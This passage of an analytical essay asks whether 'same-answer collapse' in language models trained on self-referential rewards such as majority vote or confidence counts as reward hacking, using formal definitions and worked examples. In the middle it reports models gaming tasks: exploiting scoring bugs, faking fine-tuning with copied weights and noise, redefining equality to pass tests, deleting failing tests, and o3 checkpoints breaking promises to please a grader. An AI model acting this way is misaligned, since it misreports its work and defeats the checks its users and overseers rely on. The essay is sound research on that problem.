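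Without exploration, each answer's reward under the agreement reward is its own probability. The average reward, $\sum_a p_a^2$, can never exceed the largest of these probabilities, so the leading answer never has a negative advantage. For example, if three answers have probabilities 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, the average reward is 0.345 and the advantages are +0.055, +0.005 and −0.095. The second answer's probability also rises at first, but the leader's rises faster, and the second answer's probability starts to fall once the average reward exceeds it. Hwang and Hwang also prove that exploration which treats all answers alike keeps them in the same order, so it can stop a correct minority answer from disappearing but can't put it in the lead.

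### One problem at a time

He and colleagues present an experiment on 25 randomly chosen MATH500 problems as their most direct evidence of sharpening. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on each problem separately for 100 passes, with eight responses per update. The reward was the average log-probability of the response, not majority vote. They tracked the model's greedy answer, which it produces by taking the most probable token at every step.

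On 22 of the 25 problems, training made the model more confident in its greedy answer without changing whether that answer was correct. On the other three, correctness flipped, twice from wrong to right and once from right to wrong. He et al. explain the flips by which sampled responses earned the most reward. In the two cases that improved, the greedy answer was wrong at first, but the highest-reward response was usually correct, and training moved the model toward it. In the case that got worse, the highest-reward response kept switching between right and wrong.

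The two improvements show that "what the model already preferred" can mean more than one thing. Greedy decoding produced one response, but another had a higher average log-probability, although both results came from the same token probabilities. Average log-probability was the reward, so training moved the model toward the second response. A self-referential reward therefore uses one of several possible rankings of the model's outputs, and the choice of formula can determine which response ranks first.

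He and colleagues then chose six problems on which the highest-reward response was mostly wrong, trained the model on each one separately, and tested it on two other problems. Its answers to both changed from wrong to right. They conclude that sharpening can generalize even from a model's mistakes. However, these were the same two problems that had improved when the model was trained on them directly, so more confidence was already known to help on them.

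Still, training on one problem clearly changed the answers to others, and the theorem has no term for this effect. The 25-problem experiment excluded such effects by design, so it supports the sharpening view in the setting where that view is least in doubt. It doesn't show what happens when thousands of problems share one set of parameters. Ding therefore objects that a theory of single problems can't explain why all the problems would end up with the same answer.

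### A rise and a fall from sharpening alone

A calculation with Ding's formula shows that sharpening can make accuracy rise and then fall while the reward keeps increasing, even when the model develops no new behaviour.

Suppose a model trains with a majority-vote reward on 100 problems, each with two possible answers, and that no problem affects any other. It starts out giving the correct answer with probability 0.70 on 50 problems and 0.48 on the other 50, so its accuracy is 59%. The first 50 sharpen quickly toward the correct answer. The other 50 hardly change at first, because the vote goes one way almost as often as the other. Accuracy therefore climbs to about 64%, then falls toward 50% as the second group sharpens toward the wrong answer. The average majority-vote reward rises throughout.

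A curve of this shape is thus weak evidence that training has found a weakness in the reward. How far accuracy falls is more informative. Under the theorem's assumptions, accuracy on the training problems ends at the starting model's majority-vote accuracy, which is the share of problems where its majority answer was correct. In the example this is 50%, lower than the 59% accuracy of a single sample, because a wrong answer had a narrow majority on half of the problems. Most starting models do better with voting than with a single sample, so sharpening alone should make them more accurate.

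Sharpening might explain the slight drop in accuracy of the 14-billion-parameter model that Ye and colleagues trained, although the theorem covers only the training problems and they measured accuracy on others. It almost certainly doesn't explain the near-total collapse of their smaller model.

### Doing what the objective asked

A common defence of a collapsed model is that it only produced the agreement it was rewarded for, so any fault lies with the people who wrote the reward.

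All of this is true, but it is equally true of every reward hack, so the defence can't separate sharpening from hacking. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical account of reinforcement learning for language models, describes a model that earned points for searching often, for citations that looked well grounded and for correct formatting. Its reward held at about 0.50 while the share of exactly correct answers fell from 26.8% to 19.9%. The developers call this reward hacking and write that the model had optimized "exactly what we told it to, just not what we meant". The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise explains reward hacking as a policy optimizing the reward that the designer implemented rather than the one the designer had in mind. In one of its examples, a drone follows its objective, which rewards covering users, by hovering near them while its battery drains dangerously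 low.

A more careful defence is that sharpening on a single problem favours the output the model already produced most often, while optimizing a fixed reward can favour one it hardly ever produced. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example of reward hacking with three possible outputs, whose starting probabilities are 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02. The third output is poor, but a flaw in the reward gives it the highest score. If its reward is 0.1 higher than that of the others and $\beta$ is 0.01, the formula for the optimum multiplies its odds by $e^{10}$, about 22,000, which raises its probability from 2% to 99.8%. Under majority vote, the third output would almost never win a round against the other two.

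This difference is real, but it doesn't match how people use the term "reward hacking". *Deep Reinforcement Learning* also lists a language model that learns to write long explanations because the reward model associates length with quality. Many language models already write at length before any such training, but few people would stop calling this example reward hacking if they found out the model was one of them. A hack is more striking when the behavior was rare before training, but the behavior doesn't have to have been rare to count as a hack.

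### Full marks for every consistent policy

The best argument for the sharpening view is that any policy that gives one fixed answer to each problem earns the full majority-vote or agreement reward, whether its answers are right or wrong. With ten problems and four possible answers to each, there are $4^{10}$, or 1,048,576, such policies. Only one of them gets every problem right, while 59,049 get every problem wrong. A developer who knows only that a policy has earned the full reward can't tell which of these policies it is.

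The same holds for most of the confidence rewards. If a model always writes the same response to a prompt, the token entropy is zero, the average log-probability is zero, and the probability of the whole response is 1. These are the best possible values, whether the response is a long correct proof or three dots. Self-certainty can instead grow without limit, whichever response the model settles on. The rewards therefore favor short or repetitive text only while the model is still uncertain. This affects which consistent policy training reaches, but it doesn't give that policy a higher final score.

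If a fixed reward model overrates length, strong enough optimization leads almost any starting model to give long answers. With majority vote, however, the final answer depends on the starting model. In the two-answer example, a model that begins with shares of 0.6 and 0.4 and another that begins with 0.4 and 0.6 converge on opposite answers under the same rule, and both end with full reward. In *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling* (2026), the outcome depends on the margin, which is the probability of the correct answer minus that of the most probable wrong one. If the margin is positive, the error of a majority vote shrinks exponentially as the number of samples grows, but if it is negative, the vote settles on the wrong answer.

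He and colleagues ran two experiments that come close to testing this. They first trained the same small model with majority vote on 32 randomly chosen problems, and the majority-vote reward approached 1 while the true reward stayed high. They then selected 32 problems on which the model's majority answer was almost always wrong at the start. The majority-vote reward also rose toward its maximum, but after 100 steps none of the pseudo-labels was correct. Both runs look successful if judged only by the reward curve. The second run even improved the model's accuracy on two sets of competition problems outside the training data, so the consistent errors on the training problems did not spread to those sets.

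The starting model also strongly affects how long training lasts before it fails. He et al. trained seven models from three families with the same aggressive settings and recorded the step at which fewer than 1% of the rewards were correct. That step ranged from 14 to 195. They trace this measure to their theorem, but sharpening toward the initial majority could push correct rewards below 1% only if nearly every initial majority was wrong.

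People who call collapse reward hacking reply to the argument from equal maxima by saying that such a reward is simply a very bad proxy, because its connection with correctness has vanished by the time it reaches its maximum. *From the Inside Out* (2026) takes this view and uses the term "consistency reward hacking" for cases where a model gives consistent answers, right or wrong, to earn more reward.

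The reply defeats the claim that there is no proxy here. A reward can be compared with what the developer wanted even if its maximum is uninformative. But the reply leaves out a difference in incentives. In an ordinary reward hack, the bad output scores higher than the good one, so a model that behaves well can still gain by changing. Under majority vote, a consistent wrong answer only ties with a consistent right one. A model that always gives the correct answer gains nothing by switching, and a model that usually gives it gains most easily by giving it more often. If training only sharpened the model's existing preferences, correct majorities would survive it.

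## The view that "reward hacking" names two different things

People who disagree over whether collapse is reward hacking may be using the term for different things. *Confusion around the term reward hacking* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, separates two common uses. Some writers mean that training reinforced behaviour the developers didn't want, because it earned a high reward. Others mean that a model cheats at a task someone has set it, whatever its training rewarded. Collapse fits the first use easily but the second badly.

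### Exploited rewards and gamed tasks

The post's author calls the first "misspecified-reward exploitation". A model trained on a reward function $R$ learns to earn high reward through a strategy that the developers would have preferred $R$ not to reward. If one can write down a true reward $R'$, the model scores high on $R$ but not on $R'$. The author treats this as a property of the triple $(M, R, R')$, where $M$ is the model at one point in training. Nobody can identify it from behaviour alone, because it depends on which reward the model trained on.

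The author's examples include a robot arm that flips a red Lego block over instead of placing it on a blue one, and a boat in a racing game that circles to collect power-ups instead of racing. Another is a language model that learns to flatter users because the preference model scored flattery higher than the developers intended.

In "task gaming", a model takes shortcuts or cheats on a task described in its prompt. The author classifies every case in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), a report by METR, which tests new AI models, as task gaming. METR found models exploiting bugs in its scoring code to get impossibly high scores. The models disavowed such cheating when asked about it, so they evidently had some grasp of what the users wanted. In another METR test, OpenAI's o1-preview had to make a fine-tuning script run faster without changing what it did. After a few failed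 attempts, the model made the script copy the reference model and add random noise to the weights to imitate the effect of fine-tuning.

Some of the post's other cases are cruder. One model redefines equality in its code, so its output counts as equal to whatever the tests expect. Another writes that its response deserves a high score, to sway the language model that will grade it. A third, writing a haiku scored partly on the number of nature words, opens with "Tree tree tree tree tree".

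Both uses describe a model that scores well on a proxy but fails to do what someone intended, which is how they came to share a name. The table compares them with same-answer collapse.

| | Misspecified-reward exploitation | Task gaming | Same-answer collapse under majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy | The training reward | A measure the model knows about, such as test cases | Agreement with the group's most frequent answer |
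| Whose intention fails | The developer's | The user's | The developer's |
| Did training optimize the proxy? | Yes | Not necessarily | Yes |
| Does the model know about the proxy? | Not necessarily | Yes | No published example suggests so |

Exploiting a reward and cheating at a task often occur together, since training against weak software tests can reward a model for cheating on them. But a preference model can also teach a language model to overuse the word "genuinely", which exploits a reward without cheating at any task. Cheating also doesn't prove that a faulty reward taught it, because training on documents about reward hacking can make a model cheat, and so can training with perfectly accurate outcome labels. The author also mentions a speculation that sound rewards teach models to persist, which turns into cheating when a task is too hard.

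### How the usage shifted

In the older usage, whether behaviour counts as reward hacking depends on what the designer intended. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), an article from the AI company DeepMind, defines the term in its title as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". The Lego arm was rewarded for the height of the red block's bottom face, and turning the block over raises that face. An arm could learn to do this without any notion of reward.

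Krakovna and colleagues blame the specification, not the learning algorithm. They point out that someone testing an algorithm on a video game would count the same trick as a success. They also concede that no objective test separates a bad surprise from a good one, such as Move 37 by the Go program AlphaGo against Lee Sedol. This is less of a problem in mathematics, because a reference answer defines what the designer wanted.

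The LessWrong post cites the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, who objects to calling it reward hacking when a model such as OpenAI's o3 cheats and lies in use. The boat earned a high reward by circling, but when a user asks a deployed model to debug a program and the model deletes the failing test, it's unclear what objective the model has scored highly on. The user didn't want the test deleted, and deleting it isn't debugging. If the user had also written "don't cheat", the model would have violated its specification rather than satisfied it to the letter. Byrnes also thinks the term implies that the model cheats now because cheating was rewarded in training, which may be true but has to be shown.

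Collapse is a case of the older kind, because training really did give the boxed "0" a high reward.

### Whether a model that hacks its reward is seeking it

Alex Turner, whom the post thanks for pointing out the difference between the two uses, also objects to treating reward hacking as evidence that reinforcement learning produces models that seek reward. Turner distinguishes between a model that finds an unintended way to produce high-scoring outputs and one that chooses outputs because they score highly, valuing the reward for its own sake. Turner argues that nearly all the reward hacking seen so far is of the first kind, such as hard-coding the answers to software tests. A reward changes the model's parameters to strengthen whatever computations led to a high score, and these need not include a desire for reward.

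When the reward is based on a majority vote, training updates alone can bring a model to the maximum reward without the model representing the vote, the scorer or the developers' wish for correct answers. While the model writes one response, it can't see the others in the group, and it never receives the score as text.

Papers on collapse still often describe it as if the model had a purpose. Shafayat and colleagues write that the model learned to produce consistent responses "in order to optimize its self-assigned reward". *Co-rewarding* (2025), which proposes a more stable way to train without reference answers, describes the model as inserting a wrong but consistent answer "to maximize reward". This wording is harmless as shorthand for what the optimizer selected, but taken literally it attributes an aim to the model, which a reward curve is not evidence for.

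### Where collapse falls

Same-answer collapse meets the definition of misspecified-reward exploitation. The developers wanted correct answers, but identical answers earned full reward, so training reinforced a response that nobody wanted. The definition can also exclude ordinary popular mistakes, because it requires a strategy. Giving the same answer to every question is a strategy, but a model that works through one problem, slips, and answers "12" hasn't adopted one in any normal sense.

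The definition is less useful for mild declines. The 14-billion-parameter model that Ye and colleagues trained still solved about three quarters of the held-out problems after its accuracy fell, and the definition gives no threshold for deciding whether that counts as failing the true reward. The definition also treats $R$ as a single function, which doesn't fit well with a vote that changes with the policy. The formal definitions have to address this problem.

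Task gaming is a much worse fit. The prompt only sets a mathematics problem, and the vote happens in the training software, so the task as given includes no vote for the model to game. A boxed "0" would also be a strange way to cheat at the problem, because it fails the obvious check of whether the answer is right, whereas hard-coded outputs at least pass the tests the user supplied.

A model that derives the right answer and then boxes "0" may be cheating deliberately, or it may just have a habit of writing "0" in the box. Either would produce the same text.

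### What awareness would look like

A model that did understand majority vote couldn't see the other responses, so it would have to guess which answer they were most likely to contain. Its reasoning might include a statement that the other samples will probably answer "0", or that agreement matters here, not correctness. Such statements would support calling collapse "task gaming", especially if they led the model to change its answer.

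None of the examples published by Rahman and colleagues or Shafayat and colleagues contains anything of the kind. The two responses that Rahman and colleagues print go from a correct derivation straight to "0", without mentioning a vote or other samples. Shafayat and colleagues print three from step 1,200 of their run. One consists of the word "espionage", a dash and a boxed "1", and another of a few slashes and a boxed "1". Responses like these contain no reasoning that could reveal an aim. Five responses picked to illustrate collapse can't rule out such reasoning elsewhere in the runs.

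Other models do reason about their scorers. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied checkpoints (saved intermediate versions) of o3 from a reinforcement-learning run without safety training. In one test, a user asks for a random odd number, while a stray block of metadata shows a grader that rewards even ones. The model reasons that it should satisfy the grader and returns 4. On tests designed to bring out such behaviour, two checkpoints reasoned openly about the grader in 30–32% of transcripts, but took an action aimed at the grader in 39–42%. At least some of those actions came without open reasoning about the grader, so the absence of such reasoning doesn't prove that a model has no view of its scorer.

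Højmark and colleagues therefore measure whether a model's behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. They fine-tune two copies of a model on invented documents. In one set, the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and in the other the preferences are reversed. Both copies then face a task that they can finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. The measure is a difference between two rates:

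$$\text{grader gap} = \text{rate}(\text{grader rewards completion}) - \text{rate}(\text{grader rewards honesty}).$$

A late checkpoint broke the promise 87% of the time after fine-tuning on documents in which the grader rewards completion, and 9% of the time after fine-tuning on documents in which it rewards honesty, a gap of 78 percentage points. For an earlier checkpoint, the rates were 40% and 24%, a gap of 16 points. Before any fine-tuning, the late checkpoint broke the promise about as often as it did after the completion documents, so most of its gap came from the increase in honesty after the honesty documents.

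The LessWrong post's author holds that exploiting a reward and gaming a task become nearly the same thing only in a model that seeks reward, and knew of no such model. The o3 checkpoints weaken that claim but don't quite refute it, because the author means a model that cares about reward for its own sake, whereas Højmark and colleagues also count one that pleases the grader to achieve some other goal.

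A version of Højmark and colleagues' test would work, in principle, on a collapsed model. One copy would train on documents in which the scorer rewards agreement and the developers want correct answers, and a second copy on documents in which the scorer rewards correct answers and the developers want agreement. If both copies kept boxing "0", the answer would not seem to depend on beliefs about the scorer. If the second copy went back to boxing the answers it derived, the case for task gaming would be much stronger. The result might be hard to interpret, because small models may not connect such documents with their own situation, and the extra fine-tuning could undo the collapse by itself. Højmark and colleagues tested o3 and two open models trained to hack rewards, but did not test a model that had collapsed on its own votes.

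### Why the difference matters outside training

One might object that a term defined by an outcome shouldn't depend on what the model represents. People say the boat gamed the specification without checking whether it has a concept of its score. If two models give the same wrong answers and earn the same reward, their developers have the same problem, whatever is going on inside the models.

This is right for misspecified-reward exploitation, whose definition doesn't depend on what the model represents. The definition does depend on the model's history. Oddly, if a model cheats to get a high score in a coding environment, the label depends on whether anyone used that score to train it, even though the cheating is identical either way.

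The reply is that the two uses lead to different predictions once the model leaves training. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026), a shorter account of the same study, gives the example of a model that has learned always to mark difficult software tests as skipped. This model hacks its reward through a narrow habit, without reasoning about reward. The habit should persist when it is no longer rewarded and disappear when nothing triggers it. A model that games tasks should instead look for whatever the new scorer rewards.

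*Co-rewarding* compared models before and after they collapsed in mathematics training, using two sets of coding problems and MMLU-Pro, a broad set of exam questions. Models that had collapsed under self-certainty or entropy rewards also repeated themselves on these tests, and their scores fell. The model that had collapsed under majority vote did about as well as before. The paper suggests that this model's collapse affected only the boxed answer, which these tests don't use.

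The repetition looks like a habit, since a model trying to do well on a coding test gains nothing by repeating itself. The majority-vote result is harder to interpret, because a model with a narrow habit of boxing "0" would still write normal code, and so would a model that understood the vote and expected a different scorer for code. Telling them apart would require keeping the boxed mathematics problems and changing only what the model believes about the scoring.

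The choice of remedy depends on the same question. The post's author suggests countering task gaming by working on the model's character, so that it cares less about appearing successful and admits defeat more readily. Changing the training data has prevented collapse, at least for a while. Shafayat and colleagues trained on only the easiest third of the DAPO problems and saw no collapse in three passes through them. The majority-vote reward rose almost to 1 very early, which probably left the model little to gain from further agreement, though they warn that longer training could still cause collapse.

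## Whether the definition needs a fixed reward function

In the informal idea of an exploited reward, the reward is one fixed function that scores each response. Under majority vote, a response ending in "15" earns 1 while "15" is the policy's most common answer and 0 otherwise. The formal definitions of reward hacking were written for fixed scores, so we need to check which parts of them still work when scores change.

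### Two policies in opposite order

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, define the problem through pairs of policies. Write $J_1(\pi)$ for the average proxy reward of a policy $\pi$ and $J_2(\pi)$ for its average true reward. The two rewards are hackable if there are policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi').$$

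Moving from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ then raises the proxy and lowers the true reward. If no such pair exists, the rewards are unhackable.

Their example is a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each clean room at 1. A proxy that gives a reward of 1 for the attic and 0 for the other two rooms is hackable, because it ranks cleaning only the attic above cleaning both other rooms. A proxy that gives a reward of 1 each for the attic and the bedroom, and 0 for the kitchen, is unhackable, provided that the robot either cleans a room or doesn't.

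That last proxy becomes hackable once the robot can act at random. A robot that cleans only the attic, and only half the time, earns 0.5 from the proxy and is worth 0.5 to the owner. One that always cleans only the kitchen earns nothing from the proxy and is worth 1. Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this result. They state in the abstract that, over all stochastic policies, a pair of rewards can be unhackable only if one of them is constant, though their theorem also allows the case where both rewards put all policies in the same order. Language models are stochastic policies, so by this standard every useful but imperfect reward for a language model is hackable.

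The simplest version of the proof uses mixtures of policies. Suppose that two rewards are unhackable and neither is constant. Then some policy is best under both, and another is worst under both. Choosing between these two policies with a biased coin gives a mixture. As the bias shifts toward the best policy, the mixture's average on each reward rises linearly from the lowest value to the highest. Any third policy matches one mixture on the first reward and one on the second. If these mixtures differ, a mixture between them scores higher than the third policy on one reward and lower on the other, which makes the pair hackable. The two mixtures must therefore be the same for every policy, so the two rewards agree on every comparison.

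This argument needs average rewards that mix evenly. Skalse and colleagues get that from writing the average reward as a sum over visit counts, which record how often a policy takes each action in each state. For a model that writes one response to a prompt, the visit count of a response is its probability, so

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\, R(x, y),$$

averaged over prompts. The policy appears only in the first factor. $R$ is the same for every policy, and this is where the assumption of a fixed reward enters.

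With a self-referential reward, the policy affects both how often each answer appears and how much reward it gets. The average reward of a mixture of two policies can therefore differ from the average of their separate rewards. For example, a policy that always answers "12" has an average agreement reward of 1, as does one that always answers "15", but a policy that gives each answer half the time averages only 0.5. No fixed reward can produce this, because a mixture of two policies that both average 1 would also average 1.

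The theorem can fail when mixing is not even. Suppose a score equals a policy's accuracy up to 50% and stays at 50% for anything better. Whenever this score rises, accuracy rises too, so the pair is unhackable, yet the score is not constant and does not rank all policies the way accuracy does. The definition of a hackable pair still applies, because it uses only two numbers for each policy, and a self-referential reward does give every policy an average.

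### A starting policy to compare with

Under the theorem, nearly all proxies are hackable, so hackability is a poor way to tell good proxies from bad ones. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) object that this standard is too strict to be realistic. They argue that a definition should separate a reasonable proxy from a reward that never had anything to do with the goal. If someone trains a model on the negative of the true reward, the true reward falls, but nobody would call that hacking. They also argue that a definition should set a threshold, since a policy with mediocre results hasn't necessarily hacked anything.

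The definition meets both demands by using a base policy, which is the behaviour the designer had in mind when choosing the reward. A reward counts as a proxy if it correlates positively with the true reward over the states and actions the base policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimized for the proxy has a lower average true reward than the base policy. The proxy is hackable if at least one policy that maximizes it has a lower average true reward than the base policy.

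In one of their simulations, a few self-driving cars regulate traffic among human drivers. Average speed is a proxy for short commutes because the two are correlated under ordinary driving. The trained cars raise the average speed by blocking the on-ramps, which keeps the highway clear but stops the cars on the ramps. Commutes become far longer than under ordinary driving, so this is reward hacking.

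For a self-referential reward, the obvious base policy is the model before training, with the reward computed from its own votes. In the earlier example, sharpening raises accuracy on 100 problems from 54% to 60%. Over all the starting model's responses, the correlation between the majority-vote reward and correctness is about 0.18, which is weak but positive, so majority vote is a proxy here. Because accuracy rises, no hacking has occurred, even though the model ends up always answering 40 problems wrong.

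The definition excludes a wrong majority on a single problem for a different reason. If the model answers "12" five times and "15" three times and the truth is 15, the correlation between reward and correctness is −1. The reward was never a proxy for correctness on that problem, so it could not be hacked. The same probably holds for the 32 problems that He and colleagues selected for their wrong majorities, in which case the definition would count that run as a bad reward rather than reward hacking.

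The definition clearly counts collapse as hacking. The small model of Ye and colleagues, for example, went from 44.0% accuracy to 2.4%, far below its starting policy. The threshold gives less satisfying results in milder cases. A run that climbs from 40% to 60% and then falls back to 45% doesn't count as hacking because it ends above its starting accuracy, even though it lost a quarter of its peak accuracy while the reward was still rising. The definition also allows the model at its peak to be used as the base policy. But then the designer has to show that the reward still correlates with correctness in that model's responses, and whether the run counts as hacking depends on which saved version someone picks.

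Laidlaw and colleagues also prove a guarantee, but it applies to agreement rewards only if the reward is frozen. The guarantee is that true reward changes by at least the gain in proxy reward minus a penalty for how far the policy has moved from the base policy. The penalty shrinks as the correlation between proxy and true reward approaches 1. Suppose a problem has two possible answers and the base policy gives the correct one with probability 0.6. The correlation between agreement and correctness is then exactly 1, so the penalty vanishes and any gain in the proxy should bring a gain in accuracy. This is true if the agreement reward is frozen at its starting values of 0.6 and 0.4. If the values are instead recomputed from each policy, a policy that gives the correct answer with probability 0.1 has an average agreement of 0.82, up from 0.52, even though its accuracy is only 10%.

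### Freezing the reward at every step

One way to keep the definitions is to apply them one update at a time. At update $k$, the votes have already been counted, so the majority-vote reward is an ordinary function $R_k$ that assigns 1 to the current majority answer to each problem. We can then compare $R_k$ with correctness.

On one problem with two answers, $R_k$ is either identical to the verifiable reward or its exact opposite. On many problems, the theorem applies, and the pair is hackable unless the majority is right on every problem. This holds both in the first hundred steps, when accuracy rises, and in the last hundred, when it collapses, so the definition applied this way doesn't distinguish between them.

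It also doesn't settle whether the run as a whole counts as reward hacking, because the reward curve that a developer watches combines values from different functions. Suppose again that the probability of "12" rises from 5/8 to 6/8 in one update. The average agreement reward rises from 0.531 to 0.625, but under the old reward values the new policy would average only 0.5625. So a third of the apparent gain comes from the policy scoring better under the old reward, and the rest comes from the increased reward for the answer that the policy already favoured.

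For majority vote with many samples, the second part is zero as long as the majority answer to each problem stays the same. Training is then equivalent to training against a fixed answer key that contains the starting model's majority answers. The sharpening theorem of He and colleagues assumes this situation. The ordinary definitions apply here without adjustment, because the proxy is fixed and wrong on some problems.

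Same-answer collapse breaks the equivalence, because majorities have to change before every problem can end with the same one. In the collapsed run of Ye and colleagues, almost every answer was "1" by the end. Scored against the votes at the start of training, the final policy would presumably do terribly, since few of the first majority answers can have been "1". Reward and accuracy would both have fallen, so the run would not count as a hack of the first reward function. Scored against the votes at the end, the final policy gets nearly full reward and the starting policy gets little, even though accuracy fell during training. That makes the run a severe hack of the last reward function, which didn't exist when training began. Freezing the reward therefore makes the definition precise for each update, but leaves open which frozen reward to use when judging the whole run.

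### Counting votes as a fixed rule

Alternatively, the majority-vote reward can be treated as a function of the whole group of sampled answers instead of a single response. Under this definition, it is as fixed as a reward based on a reference answer, because the vote-counting program never changes.

Take one problem, two possible answers and groups of three, and let $p$ be the probability of the first answer. With probability $p^3 + (1-p)^3$ all three agree and the group's average reward is 1. With probability $3p(1-p)$ they split two to one and the average is 2/3. The expected reward is

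$$J(p) = p^3 + (1-p)^3 + 3p(1-p)\cdot\tfrac{2}{3} = 1 - p(1-p).$$

It is 1 at both ends and lowest, at 0.75, when $p$ is one half.

Training adjusts the logit $z = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$ rather than $p$ itself. Since $dp/dz = p(1-p)$, the slope of the expected reward is

$$\frac{dJ}{dz} = p(1-p)(2p-1).$$

Ding derives the same expression for the average majority-vote update with three samples. The match is a little surprising because the update treats the votes as constants, while the slope of $J$ includes the effect of $p$ on the votes.

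To see where that effect goes, let the response being scored follow $p$ and let the two other voters follow a separate probability $q$. The first answer gets paid unless both other voters choose the second, and the other way round, so the average reward is

$$p\,[1-(1-q)^2] + (1-p)\,[1-q^2].$$

The derivative of the expected reward in $p$ is $2q-1$. Its derivative in $q$ is $2p(1-q) - 2(1-p)q$, which is zero when $q = p$. At that point, a small shift of the other voters toward the first answer helps the responses that give it exactly as much, on average, as it hurts the others. Ignoring the effect on the votes therefore doesn't change the average gradient. The same cancellation occurs for every odd group size when there are two answers.

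Ding also computes the average update when the algorithm subtracts the group's mean reward, and when it then divides by the standard deviation, as GRPO does. With three samples, the first update is two thirds of the expression above and the second is $\sqrt{2}$ times that expression, so all three average updates point in the same direction and differ only in size.

Hwang and Hwang prove a similar result for more than two answers. They also hold the reward constant in each update, but training on the agreement reward with exploration still increases one fixed function of the answer probabilities, though that function isn't the average reward. Training therefore always settles at a single policy instead of cycling.

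Once $J$ is fixed, the definition of a hackable pair applies directly. Suppose the first answer is correct. Moving $p$ from 0.6 to 0.1 raises the expected reward from 0.76 to 0.91 and lowers accuracy from 60% to 10%, so the pair is hackable. We have to check this by example because the theorem no longer guarantees it. The theorem covers sets of policies that include every small variation of at least one policy. If the reward scores a group of three answers, such a set would have to include policies whose three answers depend on each other. Independent samples from one model form only a thin curve within that larger set, and Skalse and colleagues show that an unhackable pair exists for some sets this thin but not for others.

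So the definition doesn't need a fixed reward for each response. It needs only a fixed score for each policy, which majority vote provides. But its result for this example is nearly useless, because training that starts at 0.6 moves toward 1, not 0.1. To reach 0.1, the policy would first have to pass through 0.5, where the expected reward is lower than at the start, and updates on average push the policy away from 0.5.

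An unlucky streak could still push the policy past the halfway point. At $p = 0.6$, the wrong answer wins about 35% of three-sample votes, and each of those votes produces an update in the wrong direction. With small steps, these updates mostly average out. Updates on other problems could also push the policy past the halfway point on this one, which a calculation about a single problem can't rule out.

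Skalse and colleagues deliberately make no assumption about the route that training takes through the set of policies, because the behaviour of current training methods is too poorly understood to support one. They also warn that hackability "is far from a guarantee of hacking", and suggest that later definitions weight each pair of policies by how likely training is to encounter it. This can be done for the three-sample vote. If accuracy starts above one half, small-step training almost never reaches a policy with higher reward and lower accuracy. If accuracy starts at 40%, almost all the policies it reaches are of this kind, with reward rising from 0.76 toward 1 as accuracy falls toward zero.

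A definition that took the path into account would then class the second case as hacking and the first as learning. For a single problem, this is the broad reading again, and the remedy is the same: average over all the problems that matter.

### Rewards that depend on probabilities

Unlike the vote-counting reward, the confidence rewards can't be expressed as a fixed rule for scoring a group of responses. Two models can write the same eight responses and get different confidence rewards because they assign those responses different probabilities. Scoring larger groups doesn't help, because the average of any fixed rule over a finite group of independent samples is a polynomial in the answer probabilities, and entropy, which involves logarithms, isn't one.

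One could still score each policy by averaging its confidence reward, and the definition of a hackable pair would apply to the resulting scores. But training may not increase a policy's score.

He and colleagues class token entropy and self-certainty as step-wise measures because both assess the model's whole distribution at each step. Neither depends on which token the model then draws. If every response is a single token, all responses in a group therefore get the same reward. Every advantage is then zero, and the model doesn't change, however unsure it is and however long training lasts.

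The average reward still changes with the policy. For two tokens with probabilities $p$ and $1-p$, the slope of negative entropy in the logit is $p(1-p)\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, which is positive whenever $p$ exceeds one half, so becoming more certain would raise the reward. The update leaves this out because it holds the reward constant, and the policy affects the average only by changing that reward.

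The average log-probability reward behaves in the opposite way. Its average over a one-token answer is

$$p \log p + (1-p)\log(1-p),$$

which is the negative entropy again, for every value of $p$. But it scores the token that the model drew, so likely tokens earn more than unlikely ones, and the update follows the full slope. The table compares five rewards on a one-token answer with two possible tokens. The last two columns give the slope of the average reward in the logit and the average update when the reward is held constant, without any rescaling by the standard deviation.

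| Reward | Average at $p=0.6$ | Average at $p=0.1$ | Slope at $p=0.6$ | Update at $p=0.6$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote, three samples | 0.76 | 0.91 | 0.048 | 0.048 |
| Agreement | 0.52 | 0.82 | 0.096 | 0.048 |
| Average log-probability | −0.673 | −0.325 | 0.097 | 0.097 |
| Negative token entropy | −0.673 | −0.325 | 0.097 | 0 |
| Self-certainty | 0.020 | 0.511 | 0.100 | 0 |

If the first token is the correct one, all five rewards are hackable, which can be shown with the same two policies each time. But three of the rewards would train the model toward the correct answer starting from 0.6, and the other two wouldn't train it at all. The log-probability and token-entropy rewards give the same score as each other for every policy, so a definition that uses only policies' scores can't distinguish them. Predicting what training does also requires knowing which part of the score the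 update follows.

Hwang and Hwang trained a small model to answer ten-option exam questions with a single letter, using majority vote and agreement. The same set-up would make it easy to test the one-token argument. If the argument is right, training with only token entropy or self-certainty as the reward should leave the model's letter probabilities unchanged.

These two rewards do train the model on longer outputs, but indirectly. Suppose each response has two tokens, and the first is A or B with equal probability. After A, the model gives the two candidates for the second token probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. After B, it gives each a probability of 0.5. The negative-entropy reward averages over both positions, so it is −0.51 for every response that starts with A and −0.69 for every response that starts with B. Training therefore raises the probability of A.

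Training doesn't make the model's choice after A any more certain. Both continuations earn the same reward, so on average the update leaves their probabilities at 0.9 and 0.1. Once the model always starts with A, all responses earn the same reward and training stops at an average reward of −0.16, below the maximum of zero.

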